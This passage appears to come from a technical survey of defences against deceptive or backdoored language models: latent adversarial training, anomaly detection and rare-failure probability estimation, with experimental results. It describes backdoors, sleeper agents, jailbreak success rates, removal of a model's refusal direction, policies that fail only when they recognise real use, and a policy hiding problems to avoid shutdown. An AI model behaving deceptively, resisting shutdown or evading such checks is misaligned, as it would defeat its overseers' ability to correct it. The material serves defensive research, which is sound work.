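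The Alignment Research Center proposed ways to strengthen a checker that is weaker than the policy. The checker could have more time than the policy, question the policy about each part of an action and look for inconsistent answers, or run experiments to test the policy's claims. It could also flag any part it didn't understand. As of September 2024, the Center had not prioritised research on better checkers, because it thought estimating the probability of catastrophe was more likely to be impossible than specifying catastrophe well enough.

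The Center planned to improve an imperfect checker with mechanistic anomaly detection, which looks for unusual activity inside the policy. An action might look harmless because it is harmless, or because the policy chose it to look that way. The Center hoped that the policy's computation would differ detectably between these two cases, even when the action itself looks the same.

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested a simple form of this idea. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detectors learned normal activity from easy questions with four of the Alice-like names. They then had to detect when a model used the faulty rule on hard questions with names that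 were not in their training data.

The researchers scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random abnormal case above a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Among detectors that could also use unlabelled test data, the best reported method averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. Detectors given only trusted examples did modestly worse, but their task was closer to catching a catastrophe the first time it occurs. On Llama, average scores were below 0.8 on every task except arithmetic, and many were close to 0.5.

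Earlier tests had used only the names Alice and Bob. Adding more names usually made detection harder, so the original detectors had probably relied partly on the names. Johnston and colleagues also tried a detector inspired by the measurement that detected Anthropic's sleeper agents, but it worked much less well here. This supports Burden's caution that the earlier success might have depended on how Anthropic inserted the backdoors.

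No detector worked across all models and tasks. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique might help where stakes are low, but that high-stakes use would probably require better detectors and better ways to evaluate them. When catastrophes are rare, a detector needs an especially low false-alarm rate. If one action in a million is catastrophic, a detector that flags 1% of normal actions raises about 10,000 false alarms for each real case.

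Checkers were still imperfect in 2026, when Angell and colleagues had to rely on a fallible language model as their judge.

### When training changes the situations

Hubinger's penalty uses the probability that a situation will arise in deployment, but deployment depends partly on the trained policy. Suppose people connect a policy to more equipment because it passed oversight. If this raises the share of inputs on which it could do serious harm from 0.1% to 10%, a penalty calculated from the old share is a hundred times too low.

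A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* worried that this might prevent training from converging. The adversary proposes a dangerous situation, and training makes that situation less likely to arise. The adversary then gains less by proposing it, so the pressure from training weakens and the situation becomes likely again. Training might have several stable outcomes or none.

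The commenter also suggested several solutions. The overseer could estimate what would happen if developers stopped training and deployed the current version immediately. It could treat everything from now on, including the rest of training, as deployment. It could watch for strange and worrying proposals from the adversary, since these amount to predictions about the world after deployment. Or it could inspect the policy directly for a property such as myopia, which avoids the question.

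The first suggestion seems the most useful for keeping the original penalty, because it gives each version of the policy a definite deployment distribution. It doesn't guarantee that repeated updates will converge. It also leaves a loophole, because the penalty is a product and a policy can reduce it by lowering either factor. A policy that would resist shutdown could lower its penalty by making shutdown requests rare, for instance by hiding the problems that would prompt them.

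### Status of the full scheme

Nobody appears to have implemented relaxed adversarial training in full, with an amplified overseer that finds descriptions, estimates both probabilities and supplies the training signal. In 2024, the Alignment Research Center called it "a high-level proposal" and expected its own methods for estimating failure probabilities to provide the relaxation the proposal needs. Researchers have had more practical success with a simpler relaxation, in which the adversary changes the policy's hidden activations instead of describing a situation.

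## Adversaries that perturb hidden activations

An overseer given a description such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" has to work out how the policy would respond. Latent adversarial training avoids that step by having the adversary change the policy's hidden activations (the intermediate numbers between input and output). The rest of the network then computes the response as usual.

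Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) presented the idea as a form of relaxed adversarial training. If a policy misbehaves only when its input contains the factors, the adversary can find and apply the change in activations that the factors would cause, without finding the factors themselves. The policy is then trained to behave well despite that change.

### One step of training

Split the policy at some layer. Let f be the part from the input up to that layer and g the rest, so that the output is g(f(x)), and let y be the desired output. Ordinary adversarial training changes the input:

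min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ( g(f(x + δ)), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Latent adversarial training changes the activations:

min_θ E[ max_δ ℓ( g(f(x) + δ), y ) ], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of the change, and ε is the largest size allowed. Work on language models mostly uses the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If ε is 6, the adversary may shift one activation by 6, or 3,600 activations by 0.1 each.

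A training step goes as follows:

1. Run the policy on a batch of prompts up to the chosen layer to get f(x).
2. Move δ in the direction that helps the adversary by several steps of projected gradient descent. Whenever δ becomes longer than ε, shrink it back. For example, changes of 3 and 4 to two activations have length 5, so a bound of 2.5 cuts them to 1.5 and 2.
3. Hold δ fixed and update the policy's parameters to lower the loss on the desired output.
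4. Train on some ordinary examples without any perturbation, so that the policy keeps its normal abilities.

Activations are continuous even when the input is text, so the adversary doesn't have to search through words, and nobody has to judge whether an edited sentence keeps its meaning.

Jermyn wanted to keep the adversary away from the last few layers, because there it could force the policy to write a forbidden word by raising that word's score, and no policy could learn to resist this. He also proposed limiting the size of each change and the share of activations the adversary may alter, perhaps to 10% of a layer. The limits are too loose if the adversary still succeeds every time.

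Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tried many layers and settled on a fairly early one for language models. They also kept each perturbed activation within the range seen in the current batch. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results by attacking four evenly spaced layers at once, each with its own bound. They perturbed only the prompt's activations.

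### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted adversary raises the loss on good behaviour, so any departure from the desired response counts as a success, including nonsense. A targeted adversary instead optimises for a particular bad behaviour, so developers have to supply examples of it.

For harmful requests, Sheshadri and colleagues used pairs of responses, one harmful and one harmless (usually a refusal). The adversary minimises

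−log P(harmful) − log(1 − P(harmless)),

and the policy minimises the same expression with the two responses exchanged:

−log P(harmless) − log(1 − P(harmful)).

Suppose a policy gives the refusal a probability of 0.9 and the harmful answer 0.01. With natural logarithms, its loss is about 0.12. If the adversary's perturbation moves the probabilities to 0.2 and 0.6, the loss rises to about 2.5. The update then makes refusal more likely under that perturbation.

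In a comparison on Llama 3, the untargeted version was about as robust as the targeted one, or slightly less so, against most attacks. It was much less robust against gradient-guided token search and attacks that write the opening words of the model's answer, but it reduced general performance less.

### The attack on the twenty-switch network

The network's harm score is 5h − 1, and h is 0 on every input but one. With ten switches on, changing any single switch leaves the score at −1. But an adversary that can change h directly can follow a gradient, because each 0.1 added to h raises the score by 0.5. Adding 0.3 gives a score of 0.5, which is a failure, and the adversary doesn't need to find the input that would cause one.

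Training can respond by lowering the output weight, the 5 in the formula. How far it has to go depends on the bound:

| Largest change to h | Worst score under attack, before training | Output weight at which the attack stops working | Score with all twenty switches on, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.5 | 5 (no change needed) | 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.33 | 2.33 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

With a bound of 0.3, training defeats the attack but does not fix the real failure. To fix it, the adversary must be able to raise h by 1, because the failing input does. More generally, training near an input x protects against another input x′ only if f(x′) lies within ε of f(x) and the adversary's search finds the worst perturbation in that region.

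A commenter on *Latent Adversarial Training* pointed out that the RSA-2048 policy might have one activation that is very large when the policy has received the factors and very small otherwise. An adversary that can make only small changes to each activation would have to produce the large value indirectly, through the activations that feed into it, and this might be as hard as factoring the number. The commenter suggested limiting the total change instead, so that the adversary could make one large change or many small ones. The L2 bound works roughly this way.

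A generous bound can make training correct failures that no real input can cause. Suppose one of the twenty switches is wired permanently off. At most nineteen can then be on, so h is always 0 and no real input can cause a failure. The adversary still adds 0.3 to h and reaches a score of 0.5, and training still lowers the weight to get rid of it. Hubinger's penalty would be zero here because it is weighted by probability, and no input produces h = 0.3. The latent objective has no such weighting. Casper and colleagues acknowledged that real inputs can't produce every hidden state, and regarded the adversary's extra freedom as the source of the method's potential.

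In this small network, the unnecessary repair only adds some training time. In a large model, the same activations may also carry information the model needs for useful work. The objective can even become contradictory. If ε is large enough to turn one prompt's activations into another's, the objective requires the policy to give the first prompt's answer to both. When the first prompt is a harmful request that the policy should refuse, this could teach the policy to refuse harmless requests that it represents similarly.

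### First tests on unforeseen failures

Casper and colleagues wanted to protect models against failures that developers had not anticipated, not against attackers who can edit activations. They trained models on poisoned data to install eight backdoors in each. They then trained the models further on clean data without the triggers, using either random changes to the activations, ordinary adversarial training, or latent adversarial training with untargeted attacks.

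They ran the comparison on three tasks:

- Image classification: four of the triggers were patches added to a picture and four were natural features that some pictures already contained. The researchers also tested the models with 18 kinds of attack that were not used in training.
- Text classification: the model had to recognise injuries in Redwood Research's story snippets. The backdoors were eight mislabelled examples, each repeated 250 times in the training data. The new attacks were snippets that people had written to fool Redwood's classifiers.
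- Text generation: Llama-2-7B-chat first trained on a mixture of good and bad responses, then only on good ones. The backdoors were keywords that produced nonsensical strings.

Because improving robustness often lowers ordinary accuracy, Casper and colleagues plotted the best combinations of the two that each method achieved and measured the area under the curve. On images, latent training increased this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, for both new attacks and patch backdoors. For backdoors with natural features the difference was only 1.5%, and on text classification it was about 1%. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the image model more vulnerable to the new attacks.

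For the text tasks, "ordinary" adversarial training meant embedding-space adversarial training. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, and the adversary changes those numbers. The result need not correspond to any real word, so this is already a relaxation, applied at the first layer. The 1% gain therefore comes from attacking a deeper layer. It doesn't show how latent training compares with training against real text written by people or programs.

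The results for text generation were mixed. Latent training matched or improved on embedding-space training at making the model forget undesirable text. For removing backdoors, it did better on one data set and worse on the other, although the backdoors were the same. Under some settings and stopping times, all three methods made backdoors stronger, even though the training data contained no triggers. Adversarial training had also sometimes strengthened backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*.

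Casper and colleagues found latent adversarial training less predictable and harder to configure than ordinary adversarial training. They also chose which layer to perturb partly by how robust the resulting models were, so their comparisons show how well the method can perform after careful tuning.

### Targeted attacks on language models

Sheshadri and colleagues applied targeted attacks to jailbreaks, backdoors and unwanted knowledge. Against jailbreaks, they started from refusal training, which teaches a model to prefer refusals to harmful answers, and added both embedding-space and latent attacks. These were the attack success rates on Llama 3 8B:

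| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Rewriting by a language model | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Writing the start of the answer | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Token search (AutoPrompt) | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0% |
| Token search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus token search | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

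The added attacks took nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, and the model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The success rates depend on an automatic judge. A second judge labelled many more attacks successful but ranked the methods similarly. The researchers still found prompts by hand that got past the trained model's refusals.

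On Llama 2, they compared their method with R2D2, which trains a model against strings found by gradient-guided token search. Their method did as well or better on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes through the network and, by their own estimate, about 36 times fewer GPU hours. A large saving is plausible because finding a harmful perturbation takes a few gradient steps, while finding a harmful string takes a long search. But embedding-space training without the latent attacks took about the same computation as their method, and it had already brought the success rate of every attack on Llama 2 down to 4.3% or less. Most of the saving therefore comes from perturbing continuous values instead of searching over tokens, and less of it from perturbing deeper layers.

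For backdoors, the researchers used five models that Rando and colleagues had trained to give harmful answers whenever a keyword appeared, and they treated the keywords as unknown. Their baseline was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then added latent attacks that pushed the model towards the rejected, harmful response. To score the results, they used a separate reward model trained to give safe responses higher scores than unsafe ones.

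With the keyword present, four of the original models scored between −12.9 and −4.6. DPO alone raised these scores only to between −8.7 and −1.3, while DPO with latent attacks raised them to between 0.0 and 2.8. In the fifth model, DPO alone made the backdoor stronger, but DPO with latent attacks succeeded. Adding the attacks lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a percentage point compared with DPO alone. When the researchers also trained on another team's reconstructed guesses at the keywords, the drop reached 2.3 points for one model.

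Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge. Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove a model's familiarity with the Harry Potter books, then its knowledge of potentially dangerous biology and cyberattacks. They checked whether the Harry Potter knowledge came back when they gave the model summaries of the books. Familiarity in that test fell from 0.58 to 0.07 with an existing method, to 0.12 with their own variant of it, and to 0.04 with latent attacks added to that variant. Adding the attacks lowered the variant's MMLU score by 1.7 points.

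A tougher test was to retrain the models on just two examples of the forbidden text, up to 20 times. This recovered an average of 75% of the lost performance on the dangerous subjects after ordinary unlearning, and 60% after unlearning with latent attacks. Evidently much of the knowledge remained after both methods.

### The claim about sleeper agents

Evidence from Sheshadri and colleagues supports the claim that developers can use latent adversarial training (LAT) to remove some backdoors without knowing the trigger, if they have a rough idea of what it makes the model do. Their statement that the results "suggest that LAT is a solution to the 'Sleeper Agent' problem" is broader than this evidence supports.

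Developers need a rough idea of the hidden behaviour to use a targeted adversary. In the experiment, the hidden behaviour was to give harmful answers, and the researchers trained against a separate collection of harmful text. An adversary trained to draw out harmful advice might never push Anthropic's code-writing sleeper agent towards inserting security flaws. Developers who can't guess the behaviour could use untargeted attacks, but these gave mixed results in the text-generation experiments of Casper and colleagues and sometimes strengthened a backdoor.

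The models also differed. All had fewer than 10 billion parameters, and their backdoors depended on fixed keywords. Backdoors vary so much in strength that success on five is weak evidence of success on another. A weak baseline can also make a method look better than it is. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which did not test latent training, found that a threefold change in learning rate could decide the outcome. At the higher rate, fine-tuning on pirate-style answers removed the backdoors from the 70-billion-parameter models in fewer than 32 steps, but at the lower rate it took more than ten times as long. A failed attempt with DPO may therefore be partly due to its settings.

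It is also unclear whether latent training removed the backdoors or only suppressed them, as the pirate-style fine-tuning had. The researchers scored the backdoored models after training but did not retrain them to see whether the backdoors would return. They ran that kind of test only in the experiments on dangerous knowledge, where retraining restored more than half of the lost performance.

Jermyn's original proposal was more cautious about deception. He thought that latent training could not make a model safe once it had become robustly deceptive, because its internal computation might be too obscure for the adversary to find a switch to flip. He hoped to start early, when deception might consist of a simple circuit that detects training, connected to a switch between good and bad behaviour. A commenter asked whether the training would instead favour internal structures just obscure enough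 for the adversary to miss, and Jermyn agreed that this could happen. The backdoor experiments don't settle the question, because they didn't reward the models for being hard to interpret.

### An independent test of the side effects

Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, trained four chat models with targeted latent attacks as a comparison for their own defence. They tested the models on twelve kinds of jailbreak and gave each a safety score, which is 100 minus the average score of the attacks. The table shows each score before and after training:

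| Model | Safety | Instruction-following | Fluency | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 → 91.3 | 65.7 → 44.6 | 100 → 95.2 | 56.8 → 56.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 → 99.3 | 81.1 → 25.7 | 100 → 86.1 | 72.3 → 70.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 → 99.8 | 84.5 → 17.4 | 99.8 → 31.6 | 68.2 → 58.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 53.3 → 79.5 | 80.2 → 76.5 | 99.8 → 100 | 74.3 → 72.7 |

The safety gains are real, but they fall far short of justifying the damage to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, which lost most of their ability to follow instructions. Fluency measures how clearly a model writes when it answers a harmful request, and a plain refusal should score well, so Llama's drop to 31.6 suggests that many of its answers were garbled. Qwen kept nearly all its abilities but remained much easier to jailbreak than the others. MMLU scores hardly changed except for Llama's, so a developer who tested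 only general knowledge would have missed most of the damage.

The contrast with the earlier Llama 3 result is large, and tuning may explain part of it. Sheshadri and colleagues searched for a suitable bound in every experiment, and warned that the data, the layers and the size of the perturbation all strongly affected the results. Assogba and colleagues describe a single recipe for all four models, with a bound of 6, sixteen gradient steps for the adversary, and attacks on the embeddings and three deeper layers. Their stated objective also has no term for ordinary examples, which Sheshadri and colleagues had found important for stable training. The table therefore gives a fair picture of how the method performs when developers move it to a new model without much adjustment, but it probably understates what the method can achieve.

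Assogba and colleagues also measured how often models refused harmless requests, using about 16,000 prompts. Their own defence had limited side effects on this test, and they describe the trade-offs of the other baselines, which include latent training, as substantially worse. Their defence identifies features of the model's activations that shift when somebody wraps a request in a jailbreak, then shifts them back while the model is running, without changing its parameters. Developers can adjust the strength of this correction, whereas latent training fixes the balance between safety and usefulness in advance.

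The models in these three studies of latent training have at most nine billion parameters, so the results don't show whether the side effects would shrink or grow in the much larger models that companies deploy.

### Other variants

*Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations* (2025) uses a simpler adversary, which adds random changes to the activations of vulnerable layers, and trains the model to give its original response anyway. This takes only 20 training steps. To limit the damage to general ability, the researchers then set each parameter to a value between its original and trained values. Random changes take little compute to generate, but in a layer with thousands of activations they will rarely point in the direction that would make the model fail. In experiments by Casper and colleagues, adversarial changes usually gave better results than random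 ones of the same size.

Another variant, in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), uses statements from a personality questionnaire in place of harmful requests and answers. The adversary pushes the model to agree with undesirable statements, and the method trains the model to keep disagreeing. If a general trait lies behind many kinds of harmful behaviour, developers might not have to list each kind in advance. It is harder to see why this would help with a backdoor, since the model's general character can be good until the trigger appears.

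### Effects on how a model refuses

Latent training can also change how a model represents its safety behaviour. In many chat models, refusal depends largely on a single direction in the activations, and anyone with access to the weights can remove it. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, tested whether latent training prevents this. They compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the standard chat model, one with added embedding-space training, and one with added latent training, which used untargeted attacks on the fourth layer.

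To find the refusal direction, they averaged a model's activations over 100 harmful instructions and over 100 harmless ones, and took the difference. If r is this direction scaled to length 1, the attack replaces every activation vector x with

x − (r · x) r.

For example, if r is (1, 0), the vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). This removes the part of the activation that signals refusal and leaves the rest unchanged.

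After this attack, the model with embedding-space training still refused 38.1% of 520 harmful requests, compared with 20.4% for the standard model and 16.9% for the model with latent training. The error margins of the last two figures overlap, so latent training may not have reduced refusals, but it didn't increase them.

Latent training concentrated refusal in fewer directions, although Abbas and colleagues had expected it to spread refusal over many. Two directions accounted for about 74% of the variation between the latent-trained model's responses to harmful and harmless instructions, compared with about 54% in the standard model and 49% after embedding-space training. The refusal direction taken from the latent-trained model was also the most effective for attacking the other two models. The latent-trained model held up somewhat better against directions taken from the others, but the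 researchers did not consider this improvement definitive.

A policy can thus become more resistant to known attacks but remain just as vulnerable, or become more vulnerable, to attacks built from its own activations. These attacks require the model's weights, so the risk is greatest for models that developers release openly.

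## Estimating failure probability from a network's internals

Latent adversarial training lets the adversary set activations that no real input may produce, and takes no account of how likely they are. The Alignment Research Center proposed a relaxation that keeps the probabilities. The adversary chooses a distribution D, which can be any process for generating inputs. Developers then use the network's internals to estimate the probability that an input from D causes a catastrophe, without having to find such an input. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) turns this into a training objective:

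min_θ max_D P( C(M_θ(x)) = 1 ), with x from D.

M_θ is the policy and C is the catastrophe checker, whose faults are a separate problem. If the adversary's distribution D produced the same input every time, this would be ordinary adversarial training. With a broader distribution, the adversary doesn't have to find an input that causes a failure. If only one in a trillion inputs drawn from D caused a failure, ordinary adversarial training would gain nothing from D, but developers who could measure that probability could train the policy to reduce it.

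In *Low probability estimation*, a talk about the Center's work, Hilton (2025) applied this to a policy that behaves well until news articles convince it that the year is 2032. The content of future news is unknown, so the adversary randomises details such as the name of the president. If each of three details is convincing one time in a thousand, all three are convincing one time in a billion. An estimator might identify three neurons that each respond to one detail, and determine that harm follows if they all fire together. This wouldn't require knowing what makes any of them fire.

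### Why a deceptive policy leaves a signal

A deceptive policy that can recognise tests will almost never fail one. The Center argued that such a policy would still make occasional mistakes, and that these would distinguish it from a benign policy.

Suppose a policy misclassifies a test as real use once in ten billion inputs and then acts catastrophically. A million tests have only a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing this. A benign policy should be far less likely to take the same action, because catastrophic actions are complicated and unlikely to happen by accident. If the benign policy's probability of taking it is 10⁻²⁰, estimates that are wrong by a factor of 1,000 would still distinguish the two policies.

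The argument requires D to give some probability to inputs that make the policy fail. This is difficult for a policy that fails only when its input contains the factors of RSA-2048. Inserting random 309-digit numbers, the likely length of the factors, would succeed less than once in 10³⁰⁸ attempts. Hilton suggested that the adversary might describe a distribution, such as "inputs that hash to a long string of zeros", without being able to sample from it, which is another form of pseudo-input.

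### Modelling one layer at a time

Knowing how a catastrophe comes about can make its probability much easier to estimate. In an example from *Competing with sampling*, the checker reports a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold. If each holds on one in a million inputs, the probability of a catastrophe is their product, 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating this directly by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ inputs, but about three million are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately.

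The Center's basic method treats the policy and the checker as one long network:

1. Choose a family of distributions for describing the activations.
2. Describe the inputs from D with a member of that family.
3. Work out what the next layer does to this distribution, and replace the result with the closest member of the family. Repeat for every layer.
4. At the end, where the output is 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, read off the probability of 1.

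A Gaussian family describes the activations by the average of each one and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two vary together. A layer's output is usually not Gaussian, so the method approximates it with a Gaussian that has the same averages and covariances. The adversary can choose the averages and covariances of the input to maximise the estimated probability of failure, and training then adjusts the policy to lower it.

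The other family builds activations from independent features. Each feature is a direction v_j in the space of activations, with a random strength a_j drawn from its own distribution:

activation = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_m v_m.

Researchers often find such features with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct activations from a few active features at a time. But ordinary samples used to train an autoencoder would probably contain no catastrophes. The Center's version calculates each layer's features from those of the layer before, so in principle it can account for events that no sample contains.

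The calculation still chooses features that fit the whole distribution well on average, so it might leave out a "lethality" feature that could be essential for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for describing typical activations. The Center regarded choosing a better measure of fit as a major open question.

### Estimates for the twenty-switch network

If each switch is on half the time, independently of the others, multiplying the probabilities gives (1/2)²⁰, or exactly 1 in 1,048,576. This calculation requires no testing and works even though the harm score is flat.

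A Gaussian approximation to the number of switches that are on has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of √5, about 2.24. The network fails when h is above 0.2, which means the count is above 19.2. Under the Gaussian, the probability of failure is about 2 in 100,000, which is twenty times the true probability.

| How the switches behave | True failure probability | Estimate with independent switches | Estimate with a Gaussian count |
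|---|---|---|---|
| Each on half the time, independently | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2 in 100,000 |
| Each on 90% of the time, independently | 12% | 12% | 19% |
| All on or all off together, with equal chance | 50% | 1 in 1,048,576 | 2 in 100,000 |

Both estimates fail badly if the switches always move together, because both assume that they don't. A Gaussian that includes the covariances does better. The standard deviation of the count is then 10 instead of 2.24, and the estimate is 18%. This is still too low, but it would alert developers to the danger.

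The estimate also depends on where the approximation is made. A strict layer-by-layer method would go on to fit a Gaussian to h, which is almost always 0. In the original case, this Gaussian's standard deviation is so small that the method would put the chance of h exceeding 0.2 below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰. A Gaussian can therefore fit typical activations well and still greatly underestimate the probability of failure.

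An inaccurate estimate can still be useful for training. Let t be the number that the hidden unit subtracts, originally 19. Under the Gaussian for the count, raising t to 20 smoothly lowers the estimated failure probability from about 19 in a million to 2.5 in a million. Gradient descent can follow that slope to the repaired network without needing an example of a failure. The exact probability has no slope to follow, because it stays at 1 in 1,048,576 until t reaches 19.8 and then drops to zero.

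### Wu and Hilton's comparison

Wu and Hilton tested several estimators on small language models in a study presented at ICLR 2025. In place of a catastrophe, they used the harmless event of a model choosing one particular next token. The models always chose the highest-scoring token, so only the input was random.

The researchers used transformers, the usual architecture for language models, with one, two or four layers. They tested eight kinds of input, including random English words, Spanish tokens, fragments of Python code and hexadecimal characters. Each token was drawn independently, so the inputs were not meaningful text. For each model and kind of input, the researchers selected 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They obtained these reference probabilities by running the model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Each estimator was limited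 to the compute needed for 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs, too few for random sampling to be much use.

Two of the estimators used importance sampling on the inputs. The other two used activation extrapolation, which fits a distribution to the model's final activations or scores and calculates how often the event would occur under that distribution.

- Independent token gradients: the gradient shows which input tokens tend to raise the target's score, and the method makes those tokens more likely at each position.
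- Metropolis–Hastings: the method moves through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, favouring changes that raise the target's score. It can find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
- Quadratic logit decomposition: the method splits each observed activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part as if they were independent.
- Gaussian difference: the method fits a normal distribution to the gap between the target's score and the highest score.

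The decomposition gets n² artificial samples from n real ones, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. Sorting avoids checking them one by one. A similar method works on the twenty-switch network. Among 65,536 random inputs, about 64 have the first ten switches all on, and about 64 have the last ten all on. Combining every first half with every last half produces about 64 × 64 failures among 65,536² combinations, a rate of 1 in 1,048,576. The original sample would contain the failing input only about 6% of the time. Importance sampling guided by the harm score would have no gradient to follow.

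Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a measure inspired by the Itakura–Saito divergence. If p is the true probability and q the estimate, the error is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1.

An exact estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The measure depends only on the ratio between the estimate and the true probability, so rare events count as much as common ones, and it penalises underestimates more than overestimates. An estimate of zero would have an infinite error, so the researchers adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other tokens.

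Both importance sampling methods beat the quadratic decomposition, and the Gaussian difference was barely better than giving every token the same estimate. Of the importance sampling methods, independent token gradients worked better on smaller models and Metropolis–Hastings on larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more. The methods ranked the same when scored by squared error in the log probability.

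Wu and Hilton were still more interested in activation extrapolation. Training against an importance sampling estimate is essentially adversarial training, since it means finding inputs that cause the event and training on them. Activation extrapolation can give a positive estimate even when nobody can find such an input. For example, suppose a model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Finding an input with a given hash is infeasible, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

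The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* also relates the approach to latent adversarial training, which in a sense crudely models activations as the observed activations plus Gaussian noise and samples from that model. An estimator with a better model could concentrate on states that are more likely to occur.

The experiment was far removed from real catastrophes, because developers could block a single dangerous token. Wu and Hilton were concerned about long outputs and multi-step plans, but did not test them. As of October 2025, Hilton still described the importance sampling methods as in the lead.

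### A second look at the rankings

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a July 2026 follow-up, cast doubt on the ranking. It used the same models and inputs but objected to the adjustment formula, because fitting it requires true probabilities that developers would not have in practice. Without the adjustment, both importance sampling methods often estimated the probability of the rarest tokens as zero.

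The study replaced Wu and Hilton's measure with one that stays finite at a probability of zero and lets developers choose how much more heavily to penalise underestimates than overestimates. It also introduced an estimator that splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. The estimator simulates many activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, and makes varied copies of them, then repeats the selection and copying until some produce the token. If it keeps a tenth of the activations in each of nine rounds, the estimated probability is one in a billion.

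When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the new estimator did best on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with the quadratic decomposition on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the quadratic decomposition did better because it tends to overestimate. That bias is safer in an audit for catastrophes, but it wastes time if every false alarm leads to a long investigation.

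The new estimator samples activations from a fitted distribution with heavier tails than a Gaussian. In tuning, Gaussian versions typically had about five times the error. But a simulated activation may not correspond to any real input, which according to the study is a fundamental limitation of all such methods. The rarest reference values are also uncertain, because an event with a probability of one in a billion occurs only about four times in 2³² samples, giving a standard error of about 48%.

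### Better results on random networks

By 2025 the Center had moved to simpler networks, where it could prove more. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) studied multilayer perceptrons (networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer) with random weights. They aimed to calculate a particular network's average output over random inputs without running it on any input.

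Their method extends the Gaussian approach with cumulants, a series of numbers that describe a distribution. The first cumulant is the average and the second is the variance (or, for several variables, the covariances). A Gaussian's higher cumulants are all zero, so these measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian. For the count of switches, the third cumulant is also zero. The true failure probability is about 1 in a million, and adding a standard correction for the fourth cumulant changes the estimate from 19 in a million to about −0.7 in a million. The error is much smaller, but the new estimate is negative, which is impossible for a probability.

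Wu and colleagues proved that, for networks of width n and fixed depth, the method can reach a mean squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε² when ε is small enough. Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach the same error. The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomial functions, but the experiments used the more common function max(0, z), as does the twenty-switch network.

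In networks 256 units wide, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight layers, the most detailed versions did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in the current software a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time.

The method also worked well for rare events. Wu and colleagues changed the output to report whether a value exceeded 3, then gave the method about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. For events with a probability of around two in a million, the typical error was below 30%, even though 5,695 random samples would usually contain no such event. The method still outperformed the alternatives at probabilities as low as about two in a hundred million.

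The estimates are differentiable, so developers can train on them. To demonstrate this, the researchers trained a network 8 units wide to imitate a random network 16 units wide. The method worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary gradient descent. One possible reason is that training makes a network less random, and the guarantees hold only for random networks. This is a serious limitation because the policies that worry developers have all been trained.

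### Information lost between layers

The Center itself considered layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed. Suppose the first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes the same function again and checks that the two answers agree. The answers always agree, but an estimator that doesn't capture the function's structure treats them as independent coin tosses and gives a 50% chance of agreement. If disagreement counted as a catastrophe, the estimator would report a 50% risk when the true risk is zero.

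The proposed remedy is to detect that both layers perform the same computation and treat its result as a single coin toss. To do this, an estimator would have to model all the layers together, instead of discarding how it derived each layer's description before moving to the next.

### Activations that cannot occur

The Gaussian estimate for the repaired twenty-switch network is 2.5 in a million, but the true probability is zero. The estimate is too high because the Gaussian assigns some probability to 21 switches being on, when there are only twenty. In a larger network the error could be much worse. If a policy checks its own activations for consistency, real activations always pass, but an estimator that allows impossible combinations will assign some probability to failed checks and may predict behaviour that never occurs.

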